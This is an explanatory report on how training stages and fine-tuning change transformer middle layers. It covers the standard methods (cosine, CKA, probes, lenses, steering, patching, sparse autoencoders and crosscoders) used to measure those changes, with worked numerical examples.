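# How data, training objectives and fine-tuning shape the middle layers of neural networks

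## How a network's layers and its training stages fit together

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The first layers mainly process the input text, and the last ones mainly prepare the prediction of the next token. Many researchers think that a model's abstract capabilities, and dispositions that resemble values, form in the middle layers, and that pretraining data, training objectives and fine-tuning have much of their effect by shaping those layers.

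That sentence makes several claims, and some can be true while others are false. Training might change a network's middle layers a great deal without putting anything like a value there. It might also change what a model does while leaving those layers almost the same.

A layer's relative depth is its number divided by the total number of layers. This report defines the middle layers as those between roughly 20% and 80%, which in a 32-layer model means layers 7 to 25. Relative depth lets researchers compare networks of different sizes. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, compared fifteen models at seven relative depths from 0.10 to 1.00. The 20% and 80% cut-offs are a convention and don't mark a change in the architecture.

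### Inside a layer

Each token has a running vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In their survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the standard layer as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

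The next state is the current state plus an attention output plus a feed-forward output. The equations leave out a rescaling step called normalisation. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a query, compares it with a key from each token available to it, and turns the matches into weights that sum to 1. It then uses those weights to average the tokens' "value" vectors and adds the result to the token's state. The feed-forward part, or MLP, handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to make it wider, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to its original width. Some models, such as the Pythia family, run the two parts in parallel from the same state.

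Because every step is an addition, the state at layer 20 equals the original token vector plus the outputs of twenty attention blocks and twenty feed-forward blocks. Whatever layer 5 added is still in the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancelled it.

Some of the newest models no longer fit this equation. Hyper-connections widen the stream to several parallel copies, typically four, and each layer mixes the copies with a learned matrix. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that unconstrained mixing could amplify signals by a factor of up to 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model. They restored stability by requiring the matrices to have non-negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to 1. DeepSeek adopted that design in its 1.6-trillion-parameter model (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), and *GHC* (2026) lists several other recent models that use a simpler variant, which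 leaves the copies unmixed. Most experiments on middle layers used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and a single stream, and it is not yet known how far their results apply to models with several streams.

### Directions and superposition

The numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input are its activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions: vectors in activation space along which a concept varies. On the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

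$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ for the input $x$. Projecting the activation onto $\phi_i$ then gives an estimate of that strength, and adding more of $\phi_i$ should push behaviour towards the concept. Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders, the main measuring tools in this field, mostly build on this idea.

Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation and cite several representations that do not fit it. They also caution that the discovery of a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests does not show that the model encodes refusal only in that direction. The same caution applies to any claim about values.

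A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store far more concepts than that by using directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference. For example, if three concepts lie along unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, an activation that contains only the first concept, at strength 1, gives a reading of −0.5 on each of the other two. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller, and the interference stays tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, training that moves activations along one direction also shifts the readings of every concept whose direction overlaps with it. The hypothesis remains unproven for large models. The usual evidence is that some neurons respond to several concepts, but such neurons can arise even in networks with enough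 neurons for every concept.

### How an error at the output reaches the middle

The standard training objectives score only the model's output. From that score training computes a loss, and then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers it. To do this for a weight in the middle, it needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at that depth. Backpropagation starts from the gradient at the output and multiplies it back through the later layers. Write $J_k$ for the derivative of what layer $k$ adds with respect to the state it receives. With $L$ layers and loss $\mathcal{E}$, the gradient at layer $\ell$ is

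$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial h_\ell} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial h_L}\,(I + J_L)(I + J_{L-1})\cdots(I + J_{\ell+1})$$

Each identity matrix $I$ comes from a residual connection, the "current state plus" in the layer equation. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term with no $J$, which is the unaltered output gradient. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) derived this for image classifiers in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* and concluded that the gradient doesn't vanish even when the weights in between are tiny. They also weakened the direct path in a 110-layer classifier by multiplying each connection by 0.5. The test error stayed above 20%, compared with 6.61% when the connections were intact. The network has 54 such connections in a row, so the direct path carried only $0.5^{54}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-17}$, of the original signal.

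A two-layer network with a stream of a single number shows the arithmetic. Each layer adds its weight times its input.

- The input is 1. Layer 1 has weight 0.5 and adds 0.5, which makes 1.5. Layer 2 has weight 0.2 and adds 0.3, so the output is 1.8.
- The target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, 0.02. The gradient at the output is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2.
- Between the layers the gradient is −0.2 × (1 + 0.2) = −0.24. Of this, −0.2 came down the residual connection and only −0.04 through layer 2.
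- Each weight's gradient is the gradient at its layer's output times the layer's input: −0.24 × 1 = −0.24 for layer 1 and −0.2 × 1.5 = −0.3 for layer 2.
- A step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights to 0.524 and 0.23. The output rises to about 1.87 and the loss falls to about 0.008.

Without the residual connection around layer 2, the same output gradient would have given layer 1 a gradient of −0.04, a sixth of its actual size. The 0.2 in the factor (1 + 0.2) is layer 2's weight, so what an earlier layer learns depends on what the later layers currently do with its output. If that weight had been −1, the two paths would have cancelled and layer 1 would have learned nothing. Kaiming He and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen across a whole batch of examples.

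### The training stages

Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data and sometimes its own objective. Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, is a good example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate checkpoints from every stage.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Its objective, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets it out, is to maximise the log-probability of each token given the ones before it:

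$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining. Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses different documents, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts it as a later part of pretraining. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. The developers selected this data for code, mathematics and question answering, and mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for the later stages, so midtraining is not clearly separate from fine-tuning. They then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text that the models can handle.

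Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$. It maximises $\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the pretraining objective restricted to the answer's tokens. *WildTrace* (2026) describes it as teaching the model to imitate a target response. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for step-by-step reasoning learned from about 2.27 million such examples.

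Preference optimisation uses two answers to the same prompt, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on such comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs neither. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. Suppose a model $\pi^*$ earns as much reward $r$ as possible while paying a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r/\beta)$. Solved for the reward, this gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when two answers to one prompt compete. What remains is a loss on the model $\pi_\theta$ itself:

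$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so it can fall even while the better answer becomes less likely, provided the worse one drops further.

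In Olmo 3, the training objective mattered apart from the text. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on reasoning written by another model, Qwen3 32B, made their model worse. They then used DPO to train it to prefer answers from Qwen3 32B over poorer ones from a much smaller Qwen model. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, rose from 57.6% to 62.7%.

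In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training maximises their expected reward. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from a program that checks the result. For open conversation, Olmo 3's training used another language model as judge. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. In the Olmo 3 version, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

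Some developers use a different order. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek used SFT and GRPO to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match their output probabilities.

### LoRA and frozen layers

None of these objectives is defined in terms of particular layers. By default, the gradient alone determines which weights change and by how much, but developers can restrict which ones change. The crudest way is to freeze some layers by leaving their weights out of the update. The gradient still passes back through a frozen layer to any trainable layer below it.

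LoRA restricts the form of the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learn a small addition to it:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with exactly the pretrained model. In GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 numbers, a square matrix of that width has about 151 million weights, while a rank-4 addition to it has 98,304. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for some of their tasks. They applied LoRA only to attention matrices and left the feed-forward blocks fixed, so knowing that a model was fine-tuned with LoRA is not enough to know which parts of a layer could change.

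### What it means to shape a layer

"Training shaped a layer" can mean that training changed the layer's weights, its activations, or how later layers use those activations. In the two-layer example, a layer's activations can change while its weights stay fixed, and a later layer can start to use an unchanged activation differently.

If training changes only layer 1, raising its weight from 0.5 to 0.524, layer 2 keeps its weight of 0.2 but adds 0.305 instead of 0.3 because its input has grown. In a transformer, the activations of a frozen middle layer also shift whenever training alters the layers before it. A layer's weights can also change while its activations on a given set of texts stay the same, because a LoRA update changes a matrix but has no effect on any input $x$ for which $Ax = 0$.

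Fine-tuning usually changes activations more in layers nearer the output, and a simple explanation would be that later layers receive larger weight updates. Billa tested this in real networks by rescaling the updates so that every layer's weights changed by the same proportion at each step. In GPT-2, trained on next-token prediction, activations still changed more in later layers, but in Pythia-160m they no longer did. Both models are small by current standards, with at most 345 million parameters, but they are enough to show that the size of a weight change does not determine the size of the activation change.

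If training changes only layer 2, from 0.2 to 0.23, the value between the layers stays at 1.5 while the output moves from 1.8 to 1.845. Something similar could happen when a model learns to refuse dangerous requests: the middle layers might represent the danger as before, while later layers now act on it. An observer who saw only the refusals could not distinguish this from a change in the middle layers. A developer can rule out such a change by freezing the earlier layers and training only those above 80% of the depth. Every middle activation on a given text then stays exactly as it was, so any new response to that text must come from how the last layers use those activations.

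## How a change inside a model is measured

Most training updates every layer, so researchers have to run the same texts through the model before and after training and compare the results. Some tools measure whether the activations changed, and others identify which features changed. Others test whether a concept can be read from the activations or whether the model uses that concept. Different tools can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

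### Did the activations change?

The most direct comparison takes an activation before training, $a$, and the activation at the same layer and token afterwards, $b$, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Researchers average the cosine similarity over many tokens. A value of 1 means the direction stayed the same, and 0 means the two vectors are perpendicular. A high value can mislead if all activations share a large component. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but without their common part, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a centred version of the cosine, which removes such a shared component.

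Two other measures compare the arrangement of many examples at once. Put the activations for $n$ texts in the rows of a matrix, $X$ before training and $Y$ after, and subtract the mean of each column. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection of one set onto the other:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|Y - XQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

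Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\|\cdot\|_*$ the sum of the singular values. The other measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores the similarity between two models' activations from 0 to 1 by comparing the dot products between the activations for every pair of texts in one model with the corresponding dot products in the other. Rotating all the activations in a model doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change CKA.

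Suppose a layer's activation is (1, 0) for a harmful request and (−1, 0) for a harmless one, and fine-tuning rotates both by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (0, −1).

- The cosine similarity of each activation with its old self is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.
- The Procrustes distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 0.
- Linear CKA is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1.
- A probe trained before the rotation checks the sign of the first number. That number is now 0 for both requests, so the probe can't tell them apart. A new probe that checks the second number gets both right.

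CKA can't distinguish between sets of only two activations, because comparing any two distinct points with any other two always gives 1. Four activations at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) are enough to show a difference. Comparing them with a rotated copy still gives 1, but comparing them with a copy stretched threefold along the first axis gives 0.78.

Kornblith and colleagues want a measure that ignores rotations, partly because renumbering a network's neurons changes nothing important. Ignoring rotations makes sense when comparing two networks trained separately, but less sense when comparing one network before and after fine-tuning, because its later layers had learned to use the old coordinates. A rotation in the middle layers will disrupt the later ones unless they change as well.

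CKA can also stay high even when a layer has lost information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted the principal components of the last layer of BERT, an early transformer, one by one, starting with the smallest. For each measure, they recorded when the difference from the original layer exceeded the difference between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. CKA passed this threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted, when the accuracy of a probe for sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). The Procrustes distance passed it at about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. CKA is also too high when there are few texts and many dimensions. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports high scores for unrelated random data, which largely disappear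 with a debiased version of the formula.

### Is the concept readable?

A linear probe predicts a label from an activation $h$, with weights $W$ and $b$ that researchers fit to labelled examples:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

For classification, $g$ turns the scores into probabilities. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract. But that accuracy might come from something correlated with the concept, such as word frequency, and a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. The usual check, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is a control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels and its accuracy is subtracted from the original probe's. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its success may be due to the probe itself.

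After fine-tuning, researchers can reuse the old probe to test whether the concept is still encoded along the same direction, or train a new one to test whether it is encoded along any direction. In the rotation example, the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, so reporting only the old probe's result would wrongly suggest that training had erased the concept. Low accuracy from a new linear probe doesn't prove erasure either, since the concept may be encoded nonlinearly.

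The logit lens needs no labels. It multiplies an intermediate activation by the matrix $W_U$ that the model normally applies after its last layer:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The logit lens gives a score for every token, roughly the model's prediction if computation stopped at layer $\ell$. But middle layers may encode information in a different format from the one $W_U$ decodes. The tuned lens therefore adds a correction for each layer, $W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, trained to match the model's final prediction. This predicts the output better, but it can miss the intermediate steps that a researcher wanted to see. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned correction with the average derivative of the final state with respect to the activation, and so estimates which tokens the activation promotes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was most informative between about 38%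 and 92% of the model's depth. Comparisons across training also need to account for any change to $W_U$ during fine-tuning, because the logit lens can then give different scores for an unchanged activation.

### Does the model use it?

A model may never use information that a probe can find, so testing for use requires an intervention. In steering, researchers take the mean activation over examples with a behaviour, subtract the mean over examples without it, and add the resulting vector $v$ while the model runs:

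$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

If adding a vector scaled by a larger $\alpha$ reliably produces more refusals, then the vector's direction influences refusal, though the model may normally refuse through a different mechanism. The vector may also shift several features at once, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

The opposite test removes a probe's direction $w$ from the activation:

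$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

A drop in performance suggests that the model was using the information along $w$, although the removal may also have damaged overlapping concepts. If performance does not change, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Activation patching uses values from real inputs. Researchers run the model on a text with the property in question, save an activation, and insert it at the same place while the model processes a text without the property. If the output shifts towards the first text's output, the inserted activation carries information that the model uses. Each patch tests only one place, and a large model has a great many connections between its components. Edge attribution patching therefore uses a gradient to estimate the effect of every connection, or edge, from a component $u$ to a later one $v$:

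$$S_{u \to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x \langle \nabla_{a_v} \mathcal{L}(x),\; \Delta a_v \rangle\,\right|$$

$\Delta a_v$ is the change in the input to $v$ when $u$ receives a corrupted version of the text, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. Suppose the later layers output three times the first number of a two-number activation, so that the gradient is (3, 0). A change of 0.1 in the first number then scores 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, while a change of 2 in the second number scores 0, even if that number stores a concept that can be read from the activation.

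The estimate is exact in that example because the output is linear. In a real network it is an approximation, so it needs checking. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, applied the estimate to four fine-tuned models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. For sentiment classification, they corrupted the texts by masking the words that carried the sentiment. When they actually patched the highest-scoring edges, performance fell much more than when they patched the same number of random edges.

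### Which features changed?

Probes and steering need a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without labels, by learning to rebuild each activation $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. In the TopK version,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

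TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature. Researchers can use an SAE trained on the original model to compare which features are active before and after fine-tuning.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model with 26 layers, before and after further fine-tuning. Chopra fine-tuned four copies, one each on logical inference, mathematics problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, with 2,000 training examples for each of the first three tasks and 50 for the last. After training on logical inference, the raw activations at layer 22, which is at 85% of the depth and a little past the middle layers, had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the similarity for the sparse autoencoder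 (SAE) features was only 0.509. The 0.509 figure comes from the paper's introduction, and its results table gives 0.557 for the largest SAE. At layer 13, exactly halfway, the table gives 0.992 for the activations and 0.830 for the features.

Chopra concludes that the stable activations mask a large change in features. The SAE's weights were frozen, so any change in its output must come from the activations. But the activations changed more than a cosine of 0.960 might suggest. That cosine corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length. Chopra's SAEs also keep a feature at zero until its input passes a threshold, so a modest change in the activations can produce a large change in the features. If the threshold is 1, for example, an input that rises from 0.9 to 1.1 switches the feature from 0 to 1.1.

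It's also possible that the SAE no longer fits the tuned model. It learned to describe the original model's activations, and on unfamiliar ones it may activate features that describe them badly. Chopra's paper relates the falling similarity to earlier evidence that SAEs can have trouble reconstructing activations after fine-tuning. Measuring the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ on the tuned models would check this, but the paper doesn't report it.

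In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations in six pairs of base and chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the SAEs on the base models at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the depth. Moving from web text to chat text raised the share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. They then selected the tokens whose activations differed most between the two models (cosine similarity below 0.9). On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate, while the SAE's dictionary of features stays usable.

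This makes a complete misfit less likely as a general explanation, but a partial misfit is still possible. On the selected tokens, the SAE's squared error was still 30% to 70% of the squared difference between the two models' activations, so part of the apparent change in features could come from that error. The study also provides no direct evidence about Chopra's SAEs, which belong to a different model.

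An intervention gives better evidence that some of the drift matters. Galichin and colleagues used an SAE trained on the base model of Gemma 2 2B to find the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and the 64 that responded most in the base model. Only 5 features were on both lists. They combined each set to approximate a known direction for refusal, then tested both approximations on the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Removing the direction built from the base model's features cut the share of safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it made the model refuse fewer than 5% of the harmless requests. The SAE therefore contained features that mattered for refusal in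 the chat model, even though it fitted that model imperfectly.

### Crosscoders and false discoveries

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models together. It describes each text $x$ with one set of feature strengths $f_j(x)$ but gives every feature a separate direction in each model:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

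If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has a length near zero, feature $j$ looks exclusive to the chat model, as though fine-tuning had created it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these features are artefacts of how the crosscoders were trained. The original crosscoders kept features sparse with an L1 penalty proportional to $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, which can produce these artefacts in two ways.

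The penalty can shrink a feature's direction in one model to zero even though that model represents the concept. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, $f_j$ is 1, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of length. Representing the concept fully in the base model would remove a squared error of 0.01 but add a penalty of 0.03. The loss is therefore lowest when the base model's direction has length zero, and the concept appears to be new in the chat model. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into one feature for the chat model and another for the base model, since the penalty is the same for these two features as for one shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

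To detect both errors, they take the chat direction of a supposedly exclusive feature and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\|^2$$

They divide this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 is evidence that the feature is exclusive to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder marked as exclusive to the chat model failed tests of this kind. When the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts and does not penalise length, most of the features marked as exclusive passed.

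To test whether these features affect behaviour, they also added them to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. With BatchTopK, the more exclusive half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the less exclusive half. In the L1 version, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the others. Even with BatchTopK, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour over full responses as the crosscoder's features did.

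Crosscoders can also miss real differences, because training favors shared features, which reduce the error for two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some features for each model and force their direction in the other model to be zero. On artificial data where 102 of 2,048 concepts were exclusive to one model, this method found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually gave more false positives. They consider that a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm.

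Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, deal with fine-tuning on a narrow topic, such as a single false fact. The resulting changes are small and rare, so ignoring them hardly raises the reconstruction error. Their correction adds a loss on the difference between the tuned activation $b$ and the base activation $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \|(b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\|^2$$

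The measurement uses only the features reserved for differences, $z_\Delta$. Across ten test models, steering with the top-ranked features produced or suppressed the trained behaviour. The method did about as well as simpler methods that don't use a sparse dictionary.

None of these corrections can distinguish a new concept from an old one whose direction has changed. A concept that rotates from (1, 0) to (0, 1) during fine-tuning could appear as one shared feature with two directions, or as one feature that vanished and another that emerged. Barez and colleagues advise treating any feature supposedly exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

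### What each result permits

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained with an objective that lowered their CKA but left their predictions much the same. Li and colleagues found that in ordinary fine-tuning, the layers that changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges.

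| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine similarity | Activations kept roughly the same direction | A small change with a large effect |
| High CKA | The main arrangement of examples is similar | A rotation, or the loss of smaller components |
| Low CKA | The arrangement of examples changed | Whether behaviour changed |
| Accurate, selective probe | The information is in the layer | Whether the model uses it |
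| Logit lens shows a token | The activation already points towards that output | Whether later layers rely on it |
| Steering changes behaviour | The direction can influence behaviour | Whether the model normally works this way |
| Patching changes the output | The model uses something in that activation | How it computes the result |
| Different SAE features are active | The activations changed | Whether the SAE still fits, and whether the change matters |
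| Crosscoder feature exclusive to one model | A hypothesis about what training added | Whether the concept is new, moved or an artefact |

A claim that fine-tuning built a new concept into a middle layer needs at least two kinds of evidence. Newly trained probes should detect the concept at that layer after fine-tuning but not before, and intervening on the concept there should change the model's behavior.

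## What middle layers compute and whether capabilities arise there

The argument for placing a model's capabilities in its middle layers has two premises and a conclusion:

- Activations in the middle layers carry the most abstract and reusable information in the network.
- The model uses this information to produce its output.
- Therefore its capabilities arise in the middle layers.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on what "arise" means. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a probe can first read "Paris" from the activations at layer 15. Layer 15 may store the fact in its weights, or layers 3 to 14 may have assembled the answer piece by piece until it became readable at layer 15. Saying that a capability arises in a layer could mean that it first becomes readable there, that the layer computes it, or that the layer stores it, and each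 claim needs its own evidence.

### Which layers are most informative

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*. They used the output of every layer of several language models as an embedding, a vector that summarises a text, and scored it on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which involved classifying texts, clustering them and ranking them by relevance. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Their earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), reported average scores for Pythia 410M of 49.8% at the last layer and 53.3% at the best one.

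Part of the gain comes from picking the best of 24 layers after seeing the scores, because that layer will usually beat one fixed in advance even if all 24 are equally good. But chance alone wouldn't put the best layers near the middle so often. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, repeated the test on larger models and found that scores peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth, 10–20% above early and late layers.

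To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues measured how spread out the activations are. Put the activations of a prompt's tokens at one layer in the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. The entropy is then

$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Low entropy means the activations lie mostly along a few directions. In Pythia, entropy falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the output, forming a "compression valley". The valley deepens during training, while the earliest layers settle quickly. Skean and colleagues think the middle layers make good embeddings because they discard noise and keep what matters.

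Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion by separating meaning from wording. Their test compares an original sentence, such as "The dog chased the cat", with a paraphrase, such as "The dog ran after the cat", and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else, such as "The cat chased the dog". A layer passes if the original and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the success rate for averaged token activations often dipped in the middle layers, and only later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably.

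Probes trained to recover each input token from its activation did worst around mid-depth. So the layers at 40–60% of the depth had lost much of the wording but did not yet organise the meaning well. Entropy is lowest or has just begun to rise in these layers, and clean separation by meaning came only after the rise.

Both groups found that the last layer is often not the best, but they disagree about which layer is. Rizwan and colleagues usually found the highest benchmark scores in the last few layers, outside the range that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reported. The mix of tasks may explain some of this, because the mid-depth dip appeared in classification, retrieval and similarity tasks but not in clustering or reranking. The two groups also used different models. The first premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. Many kinds of useful information are easier to read before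 the last layer, but how much earlier depends on the task and the model.

### What causes the compression valley

Skean and colleagues attribute the entropy valley to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Pythia, trained this way, has a deep valley. In BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides, entropy stays high throughout. Among image models, AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, also had an entropy valley and gave its best classification at intermediate layers, while classification improved steadily towards the last layer in four models with other objectives.

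These comparisons use finished models that differ in architecture and data as well as in objective. Mamba predicts the next token, as Pythia does, but it passes information along through a running state instead of attention, and its curve is flatter than Pythia's. Next-token prediction alone therefore doesn't produce a deep valley.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the valley to the first token's activation, which in many transformers grows to thousands of times the length of the others within the first few layers. This lowers the entropy. For example, if four tokens have perpendicular activations of length 1, each $p_i$ is 1/4 and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If the first activation becomes ten times as long, its $p$ rises to 100/103, the others fall to 1/103 each, and the entropy drops to 0.16, although the other three activations have not changed.

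The paper proves in general that if $c$ is the first token's squared length divided by the sum of the others', the leading direction accounts for at least $c/(c+1)$ of the total squared length. To test the cause, the researchers stopped the feed-forward block in the first layer of Llama 3 8B from writing to the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This also removed "attention sinks", which are attention heads that put most of their weight on the first token and so add almost nothing to the stream.

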